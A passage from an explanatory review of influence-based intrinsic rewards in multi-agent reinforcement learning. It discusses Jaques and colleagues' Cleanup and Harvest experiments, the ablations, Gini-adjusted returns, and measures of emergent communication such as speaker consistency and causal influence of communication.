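| Stay | Influencer's policy | 1.238 | 0.365 |
| Move | Equal | 0.368 | 0.116 |
| Stay | Equal | 0.368 | 0.087 |

With policy weights, the large error occurs only on the rare steps when the influencer stays, though these steps also have the largest rewards. If the weights are equal instead, the model's poor predictions for one rare action reduce the reward by more than two-thirds at every step.

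*PIMAEX* samples alternative messages uniformly. When there are few possible messages, it uses all of them except the one the agent sent. Leaving out the real choice makes the reward much larger. In the two-action example with an accurate model, it would be 1.758 nats instead of 0.368. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also compares the real action only with alternatives, but it considers other agents' future states over several steps. It also proves that the error in the score is bounded by the error in the learned model. The sizes of influence rewards from different methods therefore can't be compared directly, even when the agents behave identically.

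Making agents act at random more often is one remedy for rare actions. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) replaced a fraction σ of expert agents' behaviour with random actions and trained models to predict the next state. Without randomness, a model cannot separate the effect of an action from the hidden intention behind it. As σ rose, the models recovered causal links more accurately, and their prediction errors under an adversarial policy fell by up to a factor of 100 in a navigation task.

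The varied data improved both the causal graphs and the predictions, which made the two appear related, but the relationship disappeared among models trained at the same σ. The benefit did not extend to rearranged layouts, where the error was 1.9 times that in the training layout at the lowest σ and 5.3 times at the highest. Random actions can also disrupt the cooperation the model is meant to learn, most visibly in a task where two agents must let each other pass in a narrow corridor.

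Computing all the alternatives also takes time. In *PIMAEX*, with N agents and M alternative messages, each agent needs (N − 1) × M extra evaluations per step. If there are nine possible messages, and therefore eight alternatives, five agents need 32 evaluations each, or 160 in total, and ten agents need 72 each, or 720 in total. *PIMAEX* saves time by processing the view of the environment once and evaluating many messages together, but this uses more memory. An agent with a model of other agents needs to run it only once for each action it could take, because each run predicts what all the other agents will do.

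### Telling influence from a shared cause

Two cars may slow down because one is yielding to the other, or because both are reacting to congestion ahead. In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) try to separate these cases by estimating the shared context from the last ten steps of observations and actions. Their network outputs a distribution over possible contexts, and they draw 64 samples from it. For each sample, they calculate the same KL divergence as in the influence reward, but with all actions weighted equally in the average. They keep a link between two cars only if the influence is strong and consistent enough across the samples.

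The result is causal only if the estimated context and the responding car's observation together account for everything that could confound the two cars' actions. The data must also contain enough examples of each action.

Teng and colleagues tested this with three simulated cars, A, B and C, whose true links they knew. B sometimes copied A's last action, and C sometimes copied B's. All three also followed a hidden preference 60% of the time, which made their actions correlated even without copying. A version of the method that ignored the hidden preference often found all four possible false links. When B and C copied 20% of the time, the full method kept both true links and selected each false link in at most 1% of cases.

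Its accuracy fell as copying became rarer. The table compares how often the full method and a version that used only the average estimate of the context found the two false links for which Teng and colleagues give figures.

| How often B and C copied | False link | Average context only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | A to C | 54% | 29% |
| 15% | C to B | 32% | 19% |
| 10% | A to C | 95% | 68% |
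| 10% | C to B | 91% | 57% |

Even at 10%, the full method found the true links 95% and 91% of the time, so its main problem was inferring influence where there was none. The test was also easier in one respect because the hidden preference stayed the same throughout each run and past behaviour could reveal it, whereas congestion changes from moment to moment. An influence reward based on these estimates would often reward A for C's actions even though both are only following the same preference.

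## What influence rewards did to group returns in social dilemmas

The definition of the influence reward does not guarantee that a group will do better with it, so the case for it depends on experiments. Jaques and colleagues presented the original experiments at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. In the main ones, groups of five agents learned to play Cleanup and Harvest.

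### Three experiments and their comparison agents

The agents learned with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient method that runs many copies of the game at once and scores each action by comparing the rewards that followed with the agent's estimate. Each agent had its own network and tried to maximize only its own reward, which for some agents included influence. Jaques and colleagues raised the weight on influence gradually, over a period they varied between 20 and 350 million steps in the basic experiment.

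Besides the influence reward, groups with influence agents have other features that plain A3C agents lack. Depending on the experiment, the agents in these groups also receive information about actions outside their view, exchange messages, or learn to predict what others will do. Any of these additions might raise returns without an influence reward, so each experiment included ablated agents that kept the additions but received no reward for influence.

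| Experiment | What earned the influence reward | Ablated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Basic influence | An action that changed others' actions in the same step | Saw others' actions, even out of view |
| Messages | A message that changed others' actions in the next step | Sent messages, but learned to do so from extrinsic reward alone |
| Model of other agents | An action that, according to the agent's own model, changed others' next actions | Learned to predict others, but earned nothing for influence |

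Jaques and colleagues tried random combinations of the learning rate, the entropy bonus (a small reward for acting unpredictably) and other settings, and reported the best combination for each kind of agent. They ran each combination five times, starting each run from a different random seed.

### The returns in Cleanup and Harvest

The table shows the collective returns at the end of training. The figures for inequity aversion come from earlier experiments by Hughes and colleagues, who penalized agents for earning more or less than the rest of the group.

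| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influential messages | 166 | 951 |
| Model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward did better than plain A3C in both games. The version that used a model of other agents had both the smallest gain, 21% in Harvest, and the largest, more than fourfold in Cleanup.

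In each game, at least one version of the influence reward beat inequity aversion, but no version beat it in both. The version with a model of other agents scored 43% higher than inequity aversion in Cleanup and 22% lower in Harvest. Basic influence scored 43% higher in Harvest and 31% lower in Cleanup, and influential messages also did better in Harvest and worse in Cleanup. Jaques and colleagues write that influence agents surpassed the best earlier results, which is true of each game taken separately.

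They also stress that inequity-averse agents need to see one another's rewards, while influence agents do not. This is an advantage for the version that models other agents, because it only needs to observe their actions. The advantage is weaker for the basic version, because its training program reads the influencees' policies, which are no less private than their rewards. So the agents that scored best in Harvest used as much private information as inequity-averse agents do, but of a different kind.

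It is unclear why the versions rank in opposite orders in the two games. In the version that uses a model of other agents, agents earned influence rewards only for influencing agents they could see, which gave them a reason to stay close together. This could explain that version's weak result in Harvest, where agents do better to spread out so that no patch loses all its apples. It doesn't explain the version's better ranking in Cleanup, where crowding should not help either because the river and the apples are apart.

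Inequity aversion is also an awkward benchmark because it works differently in each game. Hughes and colleagues found that in Cleanup, agents that dislike being ahead do their share of the cleaning, provided that most of the group has this dislike. In Harvest, it helps if agents dislike being behind, because they then fine those that eat too much. The fines preserve the apples but greatly reduce the group's reward, so another group could score higher by fining less, without showing any more restraint.

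Jaques and colleagues report the ablated agents' results only as learning curves, so the table has no row for them. In those curves, the ablated agents generally did better than plain A3C, and the influence agents did better still for most or all of training. The difference between 89 and 392 in Cleanup therefore overstates what the influence reward added, since part of that difference comes from learning to predict the other agents.

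### Tuning and discarded runs

Reporting the best of many combinations of settings favours methods with more settings to vary, since one combination may do well by luck. Jaques and colleagues say they matched the size of the search over the settings all agents shared. The influence agents had additional settings, including the weight on influence, how long that weight took to rise, the number of influencers and the measure used to compare policies. Another option gave the influencees the same reward as the influencer. The best basic agents in Cleanup used this option, so their score of 190 does not come from rewarding the influencer alone.

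As a check, Jaques and colleagues plotted the average of the five best combinations of settings for each kind of agent, with five seeds each. The influence agents kept their lead, so a single lucky combination is unlikely to explain it. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) used a stricter procedure in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. They chose their settings on three seeds, then trained the chosen agents from scratch on eight new ones. The 2019 paper doesn't describe a second round like this.

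Jaques and colleagues also discarded every Harvest run in which one agent never learned to collect apples, as Hughes and colleagues had done. The collective return in these runs was very high, because four agents strip the patches more slowly than five. Discarding them is reasonable, because otherwise an agent's failure to learn would count as a success for the group. But a run in which one agent collects very few apples stays in the average. Jaques and colleagues do not report how many runs they discarded for each kind of agent, so some Harvest averages may rest on fewer than five runs.

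### What a high return can show about cooperation

In Box Trapped, Jaques and colleagues' test with the trapped agent, the gain clearly came from opening the box. Influence agents opened it in 88% of episodes, and plain A3C agents never did. Opening it takes a moment away from eating and can nearly double what the pair collects. But the apples never run out, so the two agents barely have a conflict of interest, and the test is weak evidence about social dilemmas.

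Jaques and colleagues infer cooperation in Cleanup and Harvest from the collective return, arguing that the structure of these games means groups with higher returns must have cooperated more effectively. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) cites them for the view that collective return clearly indicates how well agents coordinate, but it also compares how equally rewards were spread among its own agents.

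The inference is partly right for Cleanup, because apples cannot grow unless some agent cleans. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found that groups of human players who contributed more also earned more. Within a group, however, players who contributed more than the group's average collected fewer apples than their peers. A high collective return therefore shows that cleaning took place, but not who cleaned or whether they collected any apples.

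The division can be extreme. Mohamed and colleagues trained five agents in Cleanup that also gained when the others did. This group produced more than any other in their main comparison, 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent ended with nothing. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned at all. Another group, trained to dislike inequality, produced about 12% less, and each of its agents did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. (These returns are not comparable with those of 2019, because the agents could see the whole map and learned by a different algorithm.)

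Jaques and colleagues saw the same split among their prosocial agents. The best weight on the other agents' rewards was 0.85 in both games, and it raised collective returns, as expected. But in Cleanup, every group that scored more than 20 points had at least one agent with no positive return. That threshold is very low, since plain A3C agents scored 89. In a smaller version of Cleanup with four agents, *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) likewise found that when agents were trained to maximize the group's return, two of the four earned nothing.

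To see whether inequality of this kind lay behind their own results, Jaques and colleagues multiplied each collective return by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns R:

G = Σ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N · Σ Rᵢ)

The sum in the numerator runs over all pairs of agents, counted in both orders. G is zero when all agents earn the same and rises as the returns become more unequal. Even with inequality taken into account, the influence agents came out ahead of the comparison agents in all three experiments.

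This measure is lenient about inequality, however. Suppose four agents earn 100 each and a fifth earns nothing. The collective return is 400 and G is 0.2, so the adjusted score is 320, or 80% of the total. Mohamed and colleagues instead use Nash welfare, a geometric mean of the returns (with one added to each return before taking the mean and subtracted afterwards). For the same five agents it is about 39, less than half their average return of 80. The group that produced 1,530 apples had a Nash welfare of only 70, although its agents averaged about 300 apples each. Without the influence agents' individual returns, we cannot tell what their Nash welfare would be.

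In Harvest the link between return and cooperation is weaker still, because apples also last longer when fewer agents compete for them. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes a version in which a beam temporarily removes its target from play. Late in training, agents use the beam to remove competitors, so the apples last without anyone holding back. The beam in the 2019 experiments fines its target without removing it, so agents could not use exactly this tactic. But the discarded runs had high returns for a similar reason, since the agent that never learned to eat did not compete for apples.

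More recent test suites record behaviour alongside returns. Guo and colleagues count the river tiles that agents clean and the apples that remain on the map. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) measures how widely a team shares the cleaning and when the last apple disappears, and compares the average return with the Gini coefficient. Jaques and colleagues examined some of their best runs on video but published no such counts. Their results are good evidence that influence agents earned higher returns in both games, but weaker evidence that the agents shared the cleaning or restrained themselves.

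### Tests by other researchers

Independent tests have been less favourable. In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) trained several kinds of agents in both games, with and without intrinsic rewards, some of which combined curiosity with empowerment. The agents learned by PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that the intrinsic rewards altered the results, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest. However, Heemskerk did not tune the settings, whereas the 2019 results came from an extensive search. The thesis shows that the gains do not appear automatically with a different algorithm, but it does not refute the original finding.

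The public code does not settle the matter either. Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues released both games in 2019 as open-source software called *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*. The description in a later copy shows results only for PPO without tuning. According to that description, A3C, the algorithm used to produce the published returns, "remains untested" in this code.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used the influence reward as a baseline in Cleanup and Harvest, with five seeds and groups of different sizes. The paper's own agents can reward and punish one another, and an added training term encourages agents that behave alike in the game to reward and punish alike. They learned stable cooperation in about 5 million steps. Dong and colleagues accept that influence can produce cooperation, but say it typically needs 100 million steps, a figure they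 take from the 2019 paper.

If so, a comparison over a few million steps tests how fast the influence reward works, not how well it works in the end. In the basic experiment, Jaques and colleagues took at least 20 million steps to bring the reward up to its full weight. The difference in speed is still a practical drawback, because a designer has to run far more training.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* reports the clearest failure of the influence reward. Its version of Cleanup has a map of only 8 by 8 cells and no beams, so agents have to walk to the waste to remove it. Across five seeds, agents with the influence reward and agents trained by a standard method close to A3C both hardly improved the collective return. The paper's own method, in which agents give part of their rewards to those that help them, did much better.

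Both of these papers promote a rival method, and authors have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method. The influence reward seems to need tuning. For the model of other agents, the best weight on influence was 0.62 in Cleanup and 2.5 in Harvest, a fourfold difference between two games with the same kind of agents. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) set the weight to 1.0 for its influence baseline in both of its games. A baseline set this way can end up with settings far from the best, though a single weight may have suited both games.

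Like influence rewards, inequity aversion is sensitive to the set-up. Dong and colleagues found that it gave unstable results in Cleanup with five agents and failed in Harvest with ten. When Mohamed and colleagues trained inequity-averse agents with PPO in a seven-agent version of Harvest, the collective return ended at −1,935 because the agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Inequity-averse agents had earned 750 in the original experiments.

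Dong and colleagues and *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest* both present their comparisons as curves, so they give no final returns to compare with 392 or 1,073. In more recent work, Guo and colleagues leave out the influence reward and compare standard methods with agents that aim for a particular balance between their own rewards and others'. Mohamed and colleagues discuss influence as a way to avoid sharing rewards, but do not test it. The original results therefore remain the main quantitative evidence for influence in these two games, and they come from the group that proposed the method.

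### Which explanation the ablations support

The gains could have come from better signals between agents, more exploration, or auxiliary learning, in which a network improves at its main task because it also trains on another one. Results from the ablated agents partly separate these explanations.

Part of the improvement came from the auxiliary task of predicting other agents, since agents that learned to do this without any reward for influence did better than plain A3C agents. The task probably taught the image-processing layer to pick out features that were also useful for acting. The influence agents did better still, and in Cleanup this comparison is unusually well controlled because the best agents of both kinds had the same learning rates and entropy bonus.

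The influence agents and the ablated agents still differed in two ways besides the reward. The influence agents put about eleven times as much weight on prediction, and they trained their models only on agents they could see. Jaques and colleagues report searching over both settings, and the ablated agents did best with a low weight and with training on all agents. More intensive training in prediction is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in returns. The reward itself seems to matter, although part of its effect may come from keeping agents close together.

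The experiment with messages best supports the explanation that the influence reward raised returns by improving signals between agents. In it, the influence reward trained only the part of the network that chooses messages, while the part that chooses actions learned from extrinsic reward alone. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the message part no extrinsic reward. The influence reward could raise returns only through the messages or through the layers that the two parts share, because it could not directly encourage an agent to clean, wait or follow another. The basic experiment also fits this explanation. One influencer in Cleanup moved only when it was going after an apple, which made its movements informative to agents that could not see the apples.

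But better signals do not explain all of the benefit. If they did, agents with a separate message channel should have scored at least as high as the basic influence agents. They scored lower in both games, 166 against 190 in Cleanup and 951 against 1,073 in Harvest. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments also differed in their networks and in which agents received the reward.

Exploration is the hardest explanation to assess. Agents can receive an influence reward at every step, long before the first apple, and it gives them a reason to keep varying their behaviour. If this reward served as an exploration bonus, influence agents should need less of the usual entropy bonus. In the basic experiment, their best entropy bonus was about a seventh of the ablated agents' in both games. In the experiment with messages, however, it was about twelve times the ablated agents', so these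 settings show no consistent pattern.

None of the ablations replaced the influence reward with another bonus of similar size, so they cannot separate the effect of influence from the effect of having more reward to learn from. Mohamed and colleagues included such a control for their own method, an agent whose added reward depended only on its own results. This control achieved the highest Nash welfare in their version of Harvest. A similar control for influence could give agents the influence rewards recorded in an earlier run, which would have the same size and timing but would not depend on the agents' current actions.

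## Influence through messages and visible actions

In Cleanup, one influencer moved only when it was going after an apple. It had no channel for sending messages, but its movements still gave the other agents information they could use. Jaques and colleagues noticed this when they watched recordings of high-scoring groups.

### Movement as a signal

The influencer stood still while the other agents wandered, waiting for apples to grow. At one point it moved towards an apple that a second agent could not see. Because the influencer rarely moved for any other reason, its movement was evidence of an apple, and the second agent's action probabilities shifted. At another point, an agent that had been cleaning the river could not see whether any apples had appeared. The influencer could see the whole apple patch and turned away from it, which indicated that nothing had grown. Its moving or staying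 still had become a binary code for whether there were apples, and Jaques and colleagues report a similar effect in Harvest.

The influence reward favours such a code because the influencer gets no reward unless the influencee responds. Suppose that half the time there is an apple the influencee can't see. If the influencer moves at random, its movement carries no information about the apple, so an influencee that learns from its own apples does best to act the same way whether or not the influencer moves. Its conditional policy then equals its marginal policy, and the influence reward is zero. If the influencer moves only when there is an apple, the influencee collects more by following. If the influencee goes towards the apple with probability 0.9 when the influencer moves and 0.1 when it doesn't, the influencer receives 0.368 nats, as in the earlier worked example. When apples are scarcer,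 the influencer moves less often and receives more reward for each movement.

This evidence is a few moments from selected recordings, with no count of how often the code appeared. The best basic setting in Cleanup also gave the influence reward to the agents being influenced, so the second agent may have responded partly because it was rewarded for doing so.

### A separate channel for messages

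In their second experiment, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a communication head, an extra output with its own policy and its own estimate of future reward. At every step, the head picks one symbol from a small set, with nine symbols in the best Cleanup runs and seven in the best Harvest runs. Sending a symbol carries no penalty, and the symbols have no built-in meaning. Economists call this cheap talk, and in earlier experiments, self-interested agents generally failed to learn to use it.

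The program combines all the agents' symbols and feeds them to every agent's network at the next step. Because of this delay, each agent can be both speaker and listener. The speaker's influence reward has the same form as before, with a symbol in place of the action:

c = Σ D( p(b | m, z) ‖ p(b | z) )

where m is the speaker's symbol and b now stands for a listener's possible actions one step later. A symbol cannot block a path or take an apple, so it affects others only through what their networks do with it.

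In the best Harvest setting, the communication head learned with a weight of 1 on extrinsic reward and 4.8 on influence. In Cleanup the weights were 0 and 2.8, so the speaker's choice of symbols did not depend on the apples it collected. Because listeners still chose their actions for extrinsic reward alone, Jaques and colleagues argue that a message must be useful to its listener to be influential.

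Influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of steps. Jaques and colleagues conclude that listeners respond selectively, when a message is relevant enough to act on. But the same pattern could arise with a listener that always listens, if the speaker mostly repeats one symbol and rarely uses others. In the earlier example, the influencer moves 90% of the time and the influencee responds equally strongly to both actions, yet the reward is above average only in the 10% of steps when the influencer stays.

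### Measures of signaling and listening

A group with a message channel may earn more reward for reasons largely unrelated to the messages, such as better policies for acting. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates two conditions for communication. Positive signaling means that a speaker's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that at least one message makes a listener behave differently than it would if the message were replaced with zeros. Most agents with a channel meet both conditions to some degree, so researchers need to measure how much.

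Speaker consistency measures signaling. It is the mutual information between a speaker's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / ( p(a) · p(m) ) ]

An agent scores highly if it sends one symbol before cleaning and another before eating. Jaques and colleagues use a version of the score scaled from 0 to 1, which is highest when each symbol goes with exactly one action. Both versions can miss signals about things other than the speaker's actions, such as what it saw three steps ago.

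Instantaneous coordination replaces the speaker's action with the listener's next action b:

IC = Σ p(b, m) log [ p(b, m) / ( p(b) · p(m) ) ]

Researchers count how often each of the speaker's messages occurs together with each of the listener's actions over many episodes, regardless of the situation. A second version counts the speaker's actions instead of its messages.

The causal influence of communication (CIC) instead substitutes messages while holding the listener's situation z fixed:

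CIC = average over z of Σ p(m | z) · p(b | m, z) · log [ p(b | m, z) / p(b | z) ]

This is the average influence reward for messages. Lowe and colleagues developed it to measure listening at about the same time as Jaques and colleagues turned it into a reward, and Lowe's group adopted the name that Jaques's group used. Both versions measure only a message's effect on the next action, so they can miss messages that take several symbols to convey or that change behaviour later.

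### Informative messages that nobody used

Lowe and colleagues tested these measures in matrix games, in which two agents each choose an action and each has a table giving its payoff for every pair of actions. Both agents see both tables. Each sends one message, in random order, and then they act simultaneously. The games had two, four or eight actions per agent, with four, six or ten possible messages.

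When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents did not learn to communicate. They settled on one action, or cycled through actions in games where one agent's gain was the other's loss. Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random for every round, to make each agent less certain of what the other would do. Speaker consistency rose to 0.19 nats in the two-action games and 0.54 in the eight-action games, compared with at most 0.02 for random messages. One agent's messages now clearly indicated its next action, so by the usual standards the agents had learned to communicate.

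But the messages had almost no effect on what the other agent did. As Lowe and colleagues calculated CIC, a message with no effect scores the logarithm of the number of messages rather than zero. With four messages, this floor is 1.386 nats. The average CIC was 1.408 in two-action games, only 0.022 above the floor, and equalled the floor to three decimal places in eight-action games.

To find out where the consistency came from, they retrained the agents under altered conditions. The table gives speaker consistency in nats.

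| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random message delivered in place of each real one | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

When random messages replaced the speaker's, nothing it sent could reach the other agent, yet its messages remained as informative about its actions as before. They were informative even when the message output had received no training. Only separate networks greatly reduced consistency, by 76% to 96%. Average payoffs were about the same in all four conditions.

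This happens because the action and message outputs share layers. For the agent to choose actions well, these layers must separate situations that call for different actions. The message output uses the same representation, so even with arbitrary weights it tends to produce different messages for different actions. The result also held when the agents remembered the previous five rounds and learned with a different algorithm.

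Lowe and colleagues tested whether the messages were useful even though they arose by accident. They trained other networks to predict an agent's action, with and without its message. Leaving out the message hardly reduced accuracy, because the payoff tables already contained the same information.

*The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) supports the same point with an experiment on small wheeled robots whose controllers came from simulated evolution. It reports that signals disappeared when the robots had a compass pointing to the food. Without the compass, a signal that other robots used appeared in two of three runs, and in the third the robots solved the task without one. The Cleanup influencer's movements likewise mattered because they gave information about apples that others could not see.

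These results bear on the message experiment in Cleanup and Harvest, where the two heads also share layers. Jaques and colleagues found that influence agents had higher speaker consistency than the ablated agents, which sent messages without a reward for influence. Shared layers can't fully explain this difference, because the ablated agents had them too. Higher consistency is evidence of clearer signaling, but it doesn't show whether other agents responded to the messages.

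### When correlation misses listening or invents it

Instantaneous coordination, a measure meant to detect listening, can be zero even when the listener uses every message. In an example from Lowe and colleagues, one agent truthfully announces which of two actions it will take, and the other picks its best response. The payoffs are random, so the best response to either announcement is the first action in half the games and the second in the other half. Across all the games, the announcement and the response therefore look unrelated.

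CIC avoids this by considering each game separately. Suppose the two announcements are equally likely in every game. Half the time, the listener has the same best response to both, so the message has no effect and CIC is zero. The other half of the time, the message completely determines the listener's action, so CIC is 1 bit. The average CIC is therefore 0.5 bits, while instantaneous coordination is zero. If the payoffs also determined the announcement, CIC weighted by the speaker's own probabilities would be zero as well, because the announcement would not vary within a game.

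*Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2021) studies how agents signal through their positions, using a game in which three pursuers chase a faster evader. The pursuers have no message channel and receive no influence reward, but they can see one another. Grupen and colleagues first trained them at higher speeds, where they learned to chase individually, and then slowed them down. These pursuers could catch the evader while moving at half its speed, whereas the comparison strategies failed at 80% of its speed. Instantaneous coordination, which measures the mutual information between one pursuer's action and another's next action, reached 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 for the other strategies.

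However, the measure also rose slightly at low speeds for pursuers programmed to run straight at the evader and ignore their teammates. Grupen and colleagues call this phantom coordination. The pursuers formed a temporary triangle around the evader because each was reacting to the evader's movements. Since the evader runs from all of them, one pursuer's move could still affect another's, but none was using a teammate's position as a signal. So part of any score in this game may reflect the chase itself, though the trained pursuers' much higher score probably includes some real response to teammates.

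### One quantity as reward and as evidence

CIC is a better test of listening than speaker consistency or instantaneous coordination, provided the agents did not train on it. If training rewards a speaker for influence, a high CIC shows that the training raised influence, but not that the messages carry information about the world. Lowe and colleagues warn that agents may exploit any single measure and recommend using several.

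The risk is greatest when both agents are rewarded for the exchange itself. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers two agents that receive intrinsic reward for influencing each other through messages. They can earn a high reward by exchanging arbitrary symbols without doing anything useful together. In their message experiment, Jaques and colleagues reduce this risk by training listeners' actions on extrinsic reward alone, so a listener gains nothing by reacting to noise.

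Part of the evidence is nonetheless circular. Influence agents showed high instantaneous coordination between symbols and actions only in steps where influence was at or above its average. By the method's own calculation, those are the steps in which the message had changed the listener's action probabilities most, so selecting them makes a strong relation between messages and actions likely. Ablated agents showed almost no such coordination, but the example of the truthful speaker shows that listeners can use messages without it. The collective return is more independent evidence because it is calculated without influence.

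### Rewarding signaling and listening separately

Communication is hard to learn because each side depends on the other. A listener has no reason to attend to random messages, and a speaker has no reason to send informative ones to a listener that ignores them. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, address this with two added losses, quantities that training tries to reduce. The speaker's loss is

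(H(m | x) − target)² − λ · H(m)

where H(m) is the entropy of its messages overall, x is everything it has experienced so far in the episode, and λ is a weight. The loss is low when the speaker uses many symbols overall but is fairly predictable in any given situation. Maximizing mutual information directly led to poor solutions, so Eccles and colleagues usually set the target at about half the maximum entropy instead of zero.

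The listener's loss is

−Σ | p(b | x) − p(b | x without messages) |

One approach trains the listener with a loss that falls as messages change its action probabilities more. A second output of the listener's network estimates what those probabilities would be without messages. The comparison covers all the messages received so far, whereas causal influence of communication (CIC) usually covers only the latest. This loss rewards the listener for being influenced, while the influence reward goes to the speaker.

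Eccles and colleagues tried both approaches in two cooperative tasks. In the first, a speaker and a listener each see a different handwritten digit. The speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and both agents earn a reward of 1 if the listener gives the correct sum. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent can easily find a treasure but never reach it, while the other can reach it but has to search several tunnels to find it. The table shows how many of 50 runs led to useful communication, judged by whether the reward exceeded a threshold.

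| Added incentive | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening loss | 88% | 64% |
| Signaling loss | 98% | 84% |
| Both losses | 100% | 94% |

Rewarding the speaker for influence produced no successful runs in the digit task and no significant gain in reward in Treasure Hunt. Eccles and colleagues point out that the messages with the most influence on a given listener need not depend on what the speaker sees. A speaker could alternate at random between two symbols that provoke different reactions and earn the full influence reward. In the digit task, however, the speaker never gained any influence over the listener.

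One possible reason the influence reward failed in the digit task but helped in Cleanup and Harvest is that the speaker in the digit task only sends messages. In Cleanup and Harvest, the speaker also acts, and its message and action heads share layers, so its symbols may carry some information about its actions before it learns to communicate. Listeners could respond to this information, and influence could then grow. No experiment has tested this explanation. The speaker in Treasure Hunt also acts and its heads share layers, yet the influence reward did not help there.

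To test whether trained agents in Treasure Hunt were communicating, Eccles and colleagues replaced the agents' messages partway through each episode with a constant symbol that normally indicated a particular tunnel. In a typical run, the listener then reached that tunnel in about 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when the messages were left alone. The researchers did not rely on their two losses as evidence of communication, because both only encourage agents to start using the channel, and most ways of satisfying them do not help with the task. All the tests were fully cooperative, and an agent that signals or listens readily may be easier to exploit where interests conflict.

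The same separation is possible for signals sent through actions. In *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2018) reward an agent when its action improves a partner's belief about something only the agent knows, such as its cards in bridge. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the partner now assigns to the truth, minus the logarithm of the highest probability it assigned earlier. If that probability rises from a previous best of 0.5 to 0.9, the agent earns 0.588 nats. If it then falls back to 0.5, the agent loses the same amount. An influence reward would be positive in both cases if the partner's behaviour changed. A drawback of the belief-based reward is that training must either read the partner's beliefs or use the agent's own model to estimate them.

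### How recent work uses the measures

By 2026 the distinction was standard. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) defines positive signaling as the mutual information between state and message, and positive listening as the causal effect of messages on actions. Other papers use these terms for different quantities. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures listening by the reward gained when communication is switched on, and speaker consistency by how similar the messages are for the same kind of event. That paper's clearest evidence is a single episode in which an agent that cannot see its prey turns around as soon as a teammate broadcasts a sighting. Scores under these definitions cannot be compared with those from 2019.

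Replacing messages directly gives stronger evidence. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports that, in a game where only the speaker knows the target, listeners were right 99.9% of the time with the real message and about 50% with a shuffled message or none. Swapping the symbol while holding the state fixed changed the probability of the listener's action by 0.998 on average. The paper limits its conclusion to this game and does not claim that people could interpret the symbols.

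Agents also don't need to agree on what a symbol means. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), agents in separate environments with few observations in common learned to coordinate through signals that they interpreted differently. Each listener only had to respond in a way that earned the reward.

Researchers now apply the measures to language models too. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, study models that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. They compare a listener's predictions when it receives the real message, no message, or a message about a different problem, and they separately measure the effect on accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, messages about the wrong problem lowered one small model's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points compared with no message, and the right content recovered 5.2 of those points. The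 two effects nearly cancelled, so adding the channel lowered accuracy by only 1 point even though the messages affected the model. Across their tests, large changes in the listener's predictions did not reliably come with better answers.

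## Must an influential message be useful to its listener?

An agent can influence another through its actions by blocking its path or taking the apple it was heading for. Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages cannot be uncooperative in this way. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nothing forces a listener to act on a message, so it is free to ignore one that has no value to it.
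2. Training adjusts the listener's choice of actions only to raise its own extrinsic reward.
3. The listener will therefore change its action in response to a message only if this helps it earn that reward.
4. So a message that has influence must be useful to its listener.

They call the conclusion a hypothesis. The design of their message experiment makes the first two statements true. Agents also ignore messages when they are free to, as in the matrix games of Lowe and colleagues, where they disregarded informative messages almost completely.

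The argument that training makes influential messages useful is weaker. Training tends to remove responses that reduce the listener's reward, but this takes time, and a response that doesn't affect the reward may never disappear. Suppose a listener stands midway between two equally good apples and goes left on one symbol and right on another. A speaker that chooses between the symbols at random, as in the objection of Eccles and colleagues, receives the full influence reward, but the listener would do just as well without the messages. So training can at most ensure that influential messages do no harm on average. Individual messages may still mislead, since a listener may gain overall from following a symbol that is right only nine times in ten.

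### The correlation between influence and reward

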